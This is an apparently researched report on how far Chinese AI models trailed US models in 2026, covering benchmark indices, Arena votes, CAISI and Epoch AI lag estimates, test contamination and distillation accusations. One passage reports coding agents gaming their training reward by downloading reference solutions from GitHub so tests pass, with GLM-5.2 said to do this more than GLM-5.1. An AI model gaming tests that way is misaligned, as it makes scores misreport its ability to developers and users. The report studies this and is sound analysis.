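Artificial Analysis also publishes what it costs to run a model through the whole index. GLM-5 cost $547, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives $2,486 for Opus 4.6 and $2,304 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort. GLM-5 cost less than a quarter as much as either model and scored one to three points lower.

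Opus 4.6's output costs nearly eight times as much per token as GLM-5's, but GLM-5 generated about 110 million tokens and Opus 4.6 about 58 million, so the saving is smaller than the difference in token prices. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports costs of $1,498 for Opus 4.5 and $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro. Those runs used the previous version of the index, so the figures are only a rough guide to what the two models would have cost on version 4.0.

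On SWE-rebench, by contrast, GLM-5 cost more per problem than GPT-5.2, which ran there at medium effort. Most of the cost of running a coding agent is also for input, where GLM-5's price advantage is smaller. In the index run, output made up nearly two thirds of GLM-5's bill (110 million tokens at $3.20 per million, or $352). Customers with long coding jobs can therefore expect a smaller saving than in the index run.

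### The same model at 50, 40 and 28

Artificial Analysis changes the index as models improve, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Version 4.0 lowered the top score from 73 to 50 by replacing three tests that the best models had nearly mastered. GLM-5's score then fell twice, although the model had not changed.

| Index version | In use (2026) | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
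|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January–June | 50 | 51 | – |
| 4.1 and 4.1.1 | June–September | 40 (estimate) | 48 | 63 |
| 4.3.2 | September–October | 28 (estimate) | – | 51 |

The 40 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.7 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. GLM-5 (Reasoning)* and the 28 from the firm's later release page, *GLM-5*. Both are estimates because Artificial Analysis had not run GLM-5 on all the new tests. The scores for the Claude models come from similar comparison pages.

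Claude Opus 5 scored 23 points higher than GLM-5 on the same version of the index. The gap appears to be one point when GLM-5's 50 from February is compared with Opus 5's 51 from the autumn, because those scores come from different versions.

The first change also widened Sonnet 4.6's lead over GLM-5, from one point on version 4.0 to about eight on version 4.1. Artificial Analysis had raised the weight of agent tasks from 25 to 34 percent, and Sonnet 4.6 had led all models on GDPval-AA, the largest of these tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026). Artificial Analysis said in June that it had also replaced τ²-Bench Telecom, on which GLM-5 had been almost perfect, with a harder banking test, and had cut the weight for avoiding hallucination, another of GLM-5's strengths, from 6.25 to 4 percent.

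GLM-5's near-tie with the US models in February therefore depended partly on that version's mix of tests. The later scores suggest that GLM-5 was weaker on harder agent work than its score of 50 implied, but they do not prove that the tie was false, since they are estimates and the new weights are also a matter of judgement. Zhipu's next models caught up on the new mix too. GLM-5.2 scored 53 on version 4.1.1, five points above Sonnet 4.6, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*.

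### Blind votes in the Arena

The Arena, formerly LMArena, began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name can't easily sway the result. The site turns the votes into ratings that work like Elo scores, with separate leaderboards for text, code, images and other uses. Because visitors write their own requests, developers can't train on the questions in advance.

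GLM-5 entered the text leaderboard with a rating of 1,452, first among open-weight models and 11th overall, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. In code it had 1,449, again first among open-weight models and sixth overall. It was tied with Gemini 3 Pro and two points ahead of Kimi K2.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,567. The expected share of votes for GLM-5 against Opus 4.6 is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(1,567 − 1,449)/400</sup>) ≈ 0.34.

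Voters would prefer Opus 4.6's code about two-thirds of the time. GLM-5 would win 50.3 percent of the time against Kimi K2.5, which is effectively a tie.

freeCodeCamp described GLM-5 as on par with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the Arena. The code ratings bear this out for Gemini 3 Pro. They also put GLM-5 much further behind Opus 4.6 than the three points on the Intelligence Index might suggest, and closer to Kimi K2.5 than it was on SWE-rebench or Terminal-Bench 2.0. People voting on code judge what they can see and try in a short time, while those two tests check whether the program passes a fixed set of tests. A model can do well at one and less well at the other. In Zhipu's own tests, for example, GLM-5 passed about as many individual checklist items as Opus 4.5 but finished fewer complete projects. A quick look at a web page might not reveal the missing parts.

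Voters tend to prefer longer answers, and headings, lists and bold type can make an answer look more thorough than it is. Voters who don't know the subject may also miss factual errors. The Arena's operators correct for style with a method they call style control. They include the length and formatting of each answer in the statistical model behind the ratings, estimate how much those features affect the votes, and then compare the models as if their styles had been the same. This adjusts for length and formatting, but not for qualities the operators don't measure or errors that voters miss. A high rating is therefore good evidence that people like a model's answers, but weaker evidence that the answers are correct.

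These limits matter most for Doubao 2.0 (Seed2.0 Pro). ByteDance reported that it ranked sixth in text and third in vision on 16 February. Its text rank is five places above GLM-5's at launch, which would make it the more popular of the two with voters, but the ranks come from different days. ByteDance gave no ratings, so readers can't calculate how often it would beat a particular rival.

The outside coding tests, GDPval-AA and the March ARC-AGI-2 results all omitted Seed2.0 Pro, a closed model, so the two Arena ranks are nearly all the independent evidence about it from the weeks after its release. The vision rank fits ByteDance's own results, in which the model led on many image tests. Neither rank measures the weaknesses ByteDance admitted, because few people will ask for an entire software library in the Arena or check an obscure fact before they vote. ByteDance's claim of general parity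 has some outside support for everyday questions and images, but almost none for long agent tasks.

### Token counts on OpenRouter

High usage doesn't necessarily show that people prefer a model, though usage figures are sometimes cited as another kind of vote. GLM-5 processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day on OpenRouter. It was listed anonymously as Pony Alpha, so Zhipu's reputation probably contributed little to that total. But the model was free, and people will try a free model without thinking it better than one they pay for.

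Forty billion tokens is also less usage than it sounds. GLM-5 used 2.2 million tokens per problem on SWE-rebench, so 40 billion would cover about 18,000 coding jobs of that size. If nearly all the tokens were fresh input, they would have cost around $40,000 at Zhipu's later list price, and less with discounts for repeated text.

According to Hugging Face, strong demand led Zhipu to raise the price of its coding subscription by 30 percent in the week the model launched. Even at the higher price, customers may have chosen the model because it was good enough for their work and cheaper than Claude.

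Token counts also favour models that use more text for the same job. On SWE-rebench, Step 3.5 Flash used almost four times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 but solved fewer problems. At that rate, it would appear almost four times as popular if equal numbers of programmers gave the two models the same work. OpenRouter's totals also exclude the traffic of customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they don't show the US models' full share of demand, let alone their ability.

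## Estimates of the gap in months

GLM-5 came within three points of the best US model on the Intelligence Index, but that score gap doesn't show how many months behind it was. Epoch AI and the US testing centre CAISI estimate the lag by converting scores into how long ago US models reached a given Chinese model's level. On Epoch AI's index, the February models were six to ten months behind at release. CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which Zhipu had claimed to match in February.

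### How scores become a lag

A tester combines each model's scores into one ability number. The tester then finds when a US model first reached the Chinese model's number and counts the months from that date to the Chinese model's release.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time a trailing developer will need to reach today's frontier, so estimating it requires a forecast. The two can differ a lot. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5 was the first Chinese model to pass OpenAI's o3, more than nine months after o3's release. Looking backward, K2.5 was less than six months behind, because no US model had reached K2.5's score before GPT-5 in August 2025.

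Even the backward-looking gap depends on what a new model is compared with, since it usually scores between two US models. K2.5, for example, scores between o3-pro and GPT-5. Its lag is 5.7 months counting from GPT-5 and 7.6 from o3-pro. A trend line through all the leading US models gives 7.3 months.

### CAISI's ability scores

On 1 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which DeepSeek had released a week earlier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI calculated its ability scores using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together.

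Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The models don't all have to be run on the same benchmarks, because the method accounts for some being harder than others.

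CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale like that of Elo scores, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. In the May table, GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points, Claude Opus 4.6 has 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 and the small GPT-5.4 mini has 749. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 460 points, so its odds are higher by a factor of

10<sup>460/400</sup> ≈ 14.

GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, and 61 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves one time in ten.

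The difference on a whole benchmark is smaller. On PortBench, CAISI's own programming test, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 4.5 times as high. A benchmark usually includes some tasks that both models solve and others that both fail, and these bring the two scores closer together.

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months.

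### What CAISI's results imply for the February claims

CAISI published no score for GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5. By one reading of its chart, K2.5 was the best Chinese model before DeepSeek V4 and scored about 200 points lower, which would give DeepSeek V4 roughly three times K2.5's odds of solving a task. US models gained about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 200 points would take them nearly four months. K2.5 came out three months before DeepSeek V4, which would put K2.5 about nine months behind the US frontier at its release. This estimate is rough because it relies on a value read from a chart and assumes that US progress was equally fast before GPT-5.

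A lower limit on the gap is safer to estimate. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but V4 was only about as good as GPT-5. If GLM-5 was no better than V4, it was at least six months behind the US frontier in February.

CAISI's previous evaluation also makes parity in February look unlikely. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released in November, and found it the best Chinese model at the time. But it trailed GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4 on agent tasks in programming and cyber security. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 56.2 percent, against 63.0 for GPT-5 and 66.7 for Opus 4. To match GPT-5.2 by mid-February, a Chinese developer would have had about three months to close that gap and make up for OpenAI's progress since GPT-5 came out in August.

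CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. By CAISI's measure, Zhipu matched GPT-5.2 about four months after it had called GLM-5 comparable to that model.

The estimated lag fell from eight months in May to six in July, but part of that drop could come from a change in tests, so it may overstate how fast Chinese models were catching up. The July results table leaves out ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests DeepSeek V4 did poorly on, and adds a second cybersecurity test that DeepSeek V4 has no score for. On the tests with scores for both models, GLM-5.2 was within about two points of DeepSeek V4, except on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, where it led by seven.

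Zhipu also claimed more for GLM-5.2 than CAISI's results support. The company placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent, a gap of about three standard errors. The gap also varies by field, which a single number for overall ability does not show. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench but similar to it in cyber security, and Opus 4.6 was only four months older than GLM-5.2.

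### DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's

DeepSeek V4 was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek reported and about eight months behind on CAISI's. DeepSeek's results put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which a Chinese model did badly.

The contrast is sharpest on three tests that DeepSeek had not reported. The table gives CAISI's scores in percent.

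| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Average of the other six tests | 92 | 87 | 88 |

The other six are SWE-bench Verified, two science tests and three mathematics tests, all public. DeepSeek V4 did as well as Opus 4.6 on those six, as DeepSeek's own results suggested.

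In PortBench, a model must rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language. Its score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. The tasks are private, and they are larger than a typical SWE-bench repair because the model must reproduce a whole program. A low score could therefore reflect weakness on large tasks as well as less benefit from questions seen in training. ByteDance and Zhipu had both found weakness on large tasks in their own February models.

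### Objections to CAISI's estimate

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, objected that the same three tests explain the huge gap in ability scores. The table supports this. CAISI weights its five fields equally and has only one test each for cyber security and abstract reasoning, so those two tests count for a lot. If the weighting covered only the nine tests in the May table, the three disputed ones would carry half the total weight.

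Each of the three benchmarks also has its own problem. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek V4 and estimated the rest with its statistical model. It didn't use the official method to score ARC-AGI-2. Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench, which matters because CAISI is a US agency judging Chinese competitors.

But dropping the three tests would also hide gaps among US models. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.6 by an average of 20 points on those three and by only five on the other six. The public tests were too easy to show much difference between any of these models. Like CAISI, *How far behind are open models?* found a larger gap on private tests. Its analysis of 17 benchmarks put open-weight models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones.

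Brand and Lambert also criticised CAISI's harness. It runs agent tasks in a simple loop called ReAct with a fixed token budget, whereas developers train their models to work in tools such as Claude Code. The harness could make the gap look too large or too small, depending on which model adapts to it better. It could have made the gap look larger for Kimi K2.5, which fell further behind Opus 4.5 in the simpler of the Qwen team's two SWE-bench harnesses.

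CAISI took some steps to be fair to the Chinese models. It ran them on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and checked the set-up by reproducing some of the developers' published scores. For GLM-5.2, it also used Zhipu's own instructions on mathematics problems, because scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without them. But CAISI tested the newest US models with some of their safeguards turned off so that they would refuse fewer tasks. The July results therefore show those models at their best, and ordinary customers may get less from them, especially in cyber security.

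In its May evaluation, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4's cost only with that of GPT-5.4 mini, after ruling out US models that were much weaker or cost much more per token. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. This comparison is reasonable for someone who believes the two models are equally good. It doesn't show how much a customer would save by replacing GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6 with DeepSeek V4, which is the kind of saving the February launches advertised.

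Brand and Lambert themselves disagree about the true gap. Brand believes that open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

### The February models on Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index also uses item response theory, but applies it to scores on whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability at which a model would score 50 percent, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 points on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

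The table uses Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026. The last three columns give each model's lag at release in months, calculated from the data in three ways. The first counts from the earliest US model that scored at least as high. The second treats models within one point of each other as equal, as Epoch AI does when comparing the two countries. The third uses the trend line.

| Model | Score | 90% interval | First US model | One-point rule | Trend line |
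|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 146.7–149.4 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 147.2 | 145.1–148.2 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 146.8 | 140.2–147.9 | 9.9 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| GLM-5 | 146.2 | 144.5–147.9 | 9.9 | 8.1 | 9.5 |

The index has no score for Doubao 2.0 (Seed2.0 Pro) or Step 3.5 Flash. The order of the four scored models is uncertain because their intervals overlap. A difference of half a point can also change a lag by months. MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 have the same lag by the first method, but the one-point rule puts M2.5 level with o3-pro and puts GLM-5 level only with the earlier o3.

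Among the US flagships named in the launch tables, GPT-5.2 scored 153.3, Gemini 3 Pro 153.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 150.0. GLM-5 was seven points behind GPT-5.2, or about six months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Kimi K2.5 was less than two points behind Opus 4.5, and their intervals overlap, so they may have been equally capable. But Opus 4.5 was not at the frontier by this measure. It scored almost the same as GPT-5, which was more than three months older, so a Chinese model could match it and still be well behind the best US model.

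The index also shows when Chinese models caught up with those rivals. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 passed Opus 4.5 on 7 April, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max passed Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on 19 May. GLM-5.2 reached 152.0 in June, close enough to GPT-5.2's score to agree with CAISI's finding. On this evidence, the claims of general parity were two to three months early, depending on the rival. By then the US companies had released newer models, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.7.

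GLM-5 scored 50 on the Intelligence Index, two months after GPT-5.2 became the first US model to reach that score. Its lag on Epoch AI's index was eight to ten months. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index in July. Epoch AI's index relies less on hand-picked weights, but it still depends on which benchmarks have results, and those include FrontierMath, where Chinese models did poorly. The shorter lag is more relevant to a customer who wants office work and small programs, and the longer one to someone judging how advanced a developer's research is.

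### Why Epoch AI's own averages differ

Epoch AI has published several estimates of the average lag, which differ because they compare different groups of models over different periods. It found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons involve many of the same models.

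The four-month figure uses a lenient rule. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark scores and recalculates the index, and an open model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. The average difference over the same period was eight points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier. Epoch AI warned that its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and US companies don't release all of their best models.

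CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 is close to the result from Epoch AI's index. The model scored 149.2 on the index, just below GPT-5, which puts it eight and a half months behind. Brand and Lambert cited the index as evidence against CAISI because it showed a gap of three to seven months for China as a whole. That gap is smaller because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released the same week as DeepSeek V4, scored 151.0 and was five months behind. CAISI's estimate therefore probably overstates how far behind the best Chinese model was in April.

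### No time horizons for the February models

METR, a research nonprofit, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's older series included the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, but as of April 2026 its newer series had no Chinese models, so it doesn't directly measure the February releases.

Such a check would be useful because a lag of several months can mean a large difference in practice. scaling01 estimates that time horizons on software tasks double about every four months. At that pace, a model eight months behind would have a time horizon a quarter as long as the frontier's, perhaps two hours instead of eight.

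### Kimi K3 and the estimates up to December 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, came much closer to the newest US models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that US leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month gap, and that Kimi K3 had "reset the AI race overnight". Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena's votes on web page design. On Moonshot's own 35 tests, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

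Kimi K3's lag again depended on the index. scaling01 calculated 1.2 to 1.6 months from the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months from a preliminary score on Epoch AI's method. Later data from Epoch AI raised the model's score from 155.5 to 157.3, which was still between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the second range did not change. Moonshot's list of tests had favoured its model's strengths. Two thirds of the tests covered vision or agent work, and none covered cyber security.

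The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in that missing field, cybersecurity, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading US models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It couldn't use any of 41 browser flaws to run code of its choosing, while the best models did so with about 20. These two tests cover only cybersecurity, so they don't contradict Kimi K3's strong results in web design.

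A model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind GPT-5.4 Pro at release. On 1 September it was still the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's data, and its lag had grown to nearly six months. Estimates that average the lag over every day of a period, such as Epoch AI's, are therefore longer than estimates based only on release days.

Estimates from the autumn were mostly six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reading furniture assembly photos in September, and six to seven months in cyber security in October. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open model in the cyber comparison. It also tied Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index, a few points behind the leaders, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found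 a somewhat smaller gap for earlier models, with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had shrunk to about 3 percent, the lowest on record. A small percentage gap can still mean a lag of many months. In February, GLM-5 scored less than 5 percent below GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's index, a difference that represented about six months of progress.

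In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months because of US export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). By Epoch AI's trend line, GLM-5 was about that far behind in February.

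## Why outside scores differ from the developers' scores

Harness, reasoning effort and chance explain part of the gap between the developers' scores and outside scores. Contamination and distillation may explain more of it, and Moonshot has cited other companies' faulty hosting of its models.

When outsiders got a lower score than the developer on the same test, hosting is the most likely of these causes. Answers that a model memorised in training are available whoever runs the test, so leaked answers raise an outsider's result on SWE-bench Verified as much as the developer's. Contamination and distillation matter more when comparing a model's scores on old tests with its scores on new ones. The table shows how each cause would change a model's standing against rivals unaffected by that cause.

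| Cause | Rerun of the same test | New problems of the same kind | Different kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | no change | falls | falls |
| Practice on similar tasks | no change | little change | falls |
| Training on a US model's outputs | no change | little change if the outputs covered such problems | falls |
| Faulty hosting | falls | falls | falls |

### How public problems reach the training data

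SWE-bench's problems come from open-source projects on GitHub, where AI companies also get much of their training code. *GLM-5* reports that Zhipu collected about 10 million pairs of GitHub issues and pull requests, some 160 billion tokens, and combined them with related source files and code changes into long training texts. Each SWE-bench problem is also a GitHub issue, and its official solution is a pull request. If Zhipu's collection includes the history of Django or SymPy, two of the projects SWE-bench uses, GLM-5 was probably trained on some of the test's problems together with their solutions.

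Keeping benchmark answers out of training data takes deliberate work. Benchmark authors can put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in their files so that developers can find and delete copies. But the original software projects don't contain this string, and the same code changes also appear in release notes and other copies of the code.

On 23 February 2026, a week after the last of the Chinese launches, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company searched for memorised answers. It gave GPT-5 the description, official fix and hidden tests of each problem. GPT-5 then questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns, varying its approach, to find out how much they had memorised. For the worst cases, a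 judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

All three models had memorised at least some of the material. Given a short piece of the problem description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix to a Django login function. Opus 4.5 named the right file and method in the astronomy library Astropy and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the corrected rule for user names. OpenAI published examples but no count for each model, and it did not test any Chinese models. Its findings therefore show that the US models were contaminated, but not whether the Chinese models were more or less so.

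OpenAI also found many faulty problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 (59.4 percent). In 49 of those 82, the tests required a detail that the description did not, such as a function named `get_annotation`. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

A model trained on the original fix can reproduce such details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this option around version 4.1. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem test, a rough estimate of how much memorization could have added to GPT-5.2's score of 80.0 percent. The true figure could be lower, because a model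 can guess some names, or higher, because memorization can also help with ordinary problems.

Later models from both countries probably benefited too. A model that solved none of the 82 faulty problems and all of the others would score 83.6 percent. Claude Opus 5, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 scored above 93 percent in Vals AI's runs, so they solved at least 67, 59 and 49 of the faulty problems, respectively. Better guessing may explain some of those solutions, but memory of the original fixes is a likely reason for many.

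Results on SWE-rebench's new problems gave little sign that China's February models were more contaminated than their US rivals. SWE-bench Pro is another check, because OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. In the Qwen team's runs, Kimi K2.5 trailed Opus 4.5 by about as much on SWE-bench Pro as on SWE-bench Verified. The gap should have been wider on SWE-bench Pro if Kimi K2.5 had relied more on leaked answers than Opus 4.5 did.

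### Practice on similar tasks

A developer can also raise a score without leaked answers by training a model on many problems built like those in the test. Zhipu made more than 10,000 practice environments for GLM-5 from real GitHub issues in thousands of projects and nine programming languages. It used an automated system similar to SWE-rebench's to turn each issue into a task with tests, then trained GLM-5 on these tasks. Zhipu also made thousands of command-line tasks with the same main parts as those in Terminal-Bench, and long-text exercises modelled on OpenAI's MRCR.

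This kind of practice is legitimate, and much of what it teaches the model is useful. Unlike a leaked answer, which helps with one problem, practice in thousands of projects should help with similar repairs anywhere. The benefit shrinks when the work takes a different form. GLM-5 held up about as well as Opus 4.5 on SWE-rebench's new problems but fell well behind it on long chains of changes in Zhipu's own test. Practice on single issues could explain that pattern, but GLM-5 might also just be a weaker model overall.

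SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes this process as normal across the industry. Designers build a new benchmark to capture the differences between models at the time, and developers then improve their scores until the test no longer separates them. On this view, a fixed set of old tests will make a trailing developer look closer to the leaders than it is, even if nobody has cheated.

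CAISI's July results for GLM-5.2 give this view mixed support. Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 12 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 19 on the private PortBench, but PortBench is harder, which widens gaps between scores. Opus 4.8's odds of success were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. GPT-5.5's odds rose from 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified to 5 times on PortBench. If leaked answers or narrow practice had helped only GLM-5.2 on the public test, both US models should have pulled further ahead on the private one. The results may instead mean that GPT-5.5 is unusually good at rewriting whole programs, or that Opus 4.8 benefited from the public test as much as GLM-5.2 did.

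Some models also learn to look up answers. A coding agent in training earns a reward when its code passes the tests, and it can sometimes pass them by downloading the reference solution from GitHub. GLM-5.2 did this more often than GLM-5.1, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A model that does this could score higher in a test with internet access than in a rerun without it.

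### The distillation accusations

Also on 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists the number of exchanges and the skills targeted for each company.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
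| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning in agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use |

An agent that takes 50 turns on each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems makes 25,000 requests. DeepSeek's total would cover about six such runs, which a company could use up just by testing a rival's model, while MiniMax's would cover about 520. The case against DeepSeek rests more on what it asked Claude to do than on volume. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers for training.

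Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but did not name that model. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and data attached to the requests. Some of this information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check those records. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it used the same post to argue for US export controls on chips.

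The US government made broader accusations in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation the core of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Of the six companies that released flagships around Lunar New Year, only ByteDance is missing from the list.

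The alleged activity of Moonshot, Alibaba and StepFun began early enough that it could have influenced their February models. The agencies accused Moonshot of collecting millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT models from mid-2025 on, and Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025. They dated StepFun's activity to late 2025 and early 2026. The accusation against Zhipu concerns billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after GLM-5, so the GPT-5.5 tokens cannot explain GLM-5's scores.

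China's government rejected the advisory. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called on the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry also called the claims groundless. It defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including US companies, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

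The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate when a company applies it to its own models. Zhipu did this in the last stage of GLM-5's training, using earlier versions of GLM-5 as teachers so that the final model would keep skills it had already learned.

### What copied answers would do to the scores

The White House's science and technology office wrote in an April memo that models built by unauthorised distillation lack the full performance of the original but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the office's director, also argued that the copied abilities may not last as US companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

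The memo's claim has a plausible mechanism. A developer that trains a new model on a rival's answers has to choose the questions, and it will tend to choose tasks that customers want done and benchmarks test. The new model gets thousands of good examples of those tasks and few or none of others. It may also learn to imitate the form of a good solution without learning how to solve unfamiliar problems.

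MiniMax M2.5 fits this description best. Anthropic attributed by far the most exchanges to MiniMax, mainly about coding and tool use, and M2.5 did much better on SWE-bench Verified than on the Intelligence Index or ARC-AGI-2. However, a company that focused its own training on coding would get a similar result. M2.5 is also small for a flagship model, which probably limits how many facts it can recall.

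The results for GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 fit the memo's claim less well. GLM-5 did just as badly on ARC-AGI-2, although Anthropic had not accused its developer, Zhipu. Kimi K2.5 did best of the four Chinese models in those results, even though its developer, Moonshot, was among the accused. ByteDance, which neither Anthropic nor the US agencies named, reported a much higher score for Seed2.0 Pro. That would support the memo's claim, but it is only one model's score, and ByteDance reported it itself.

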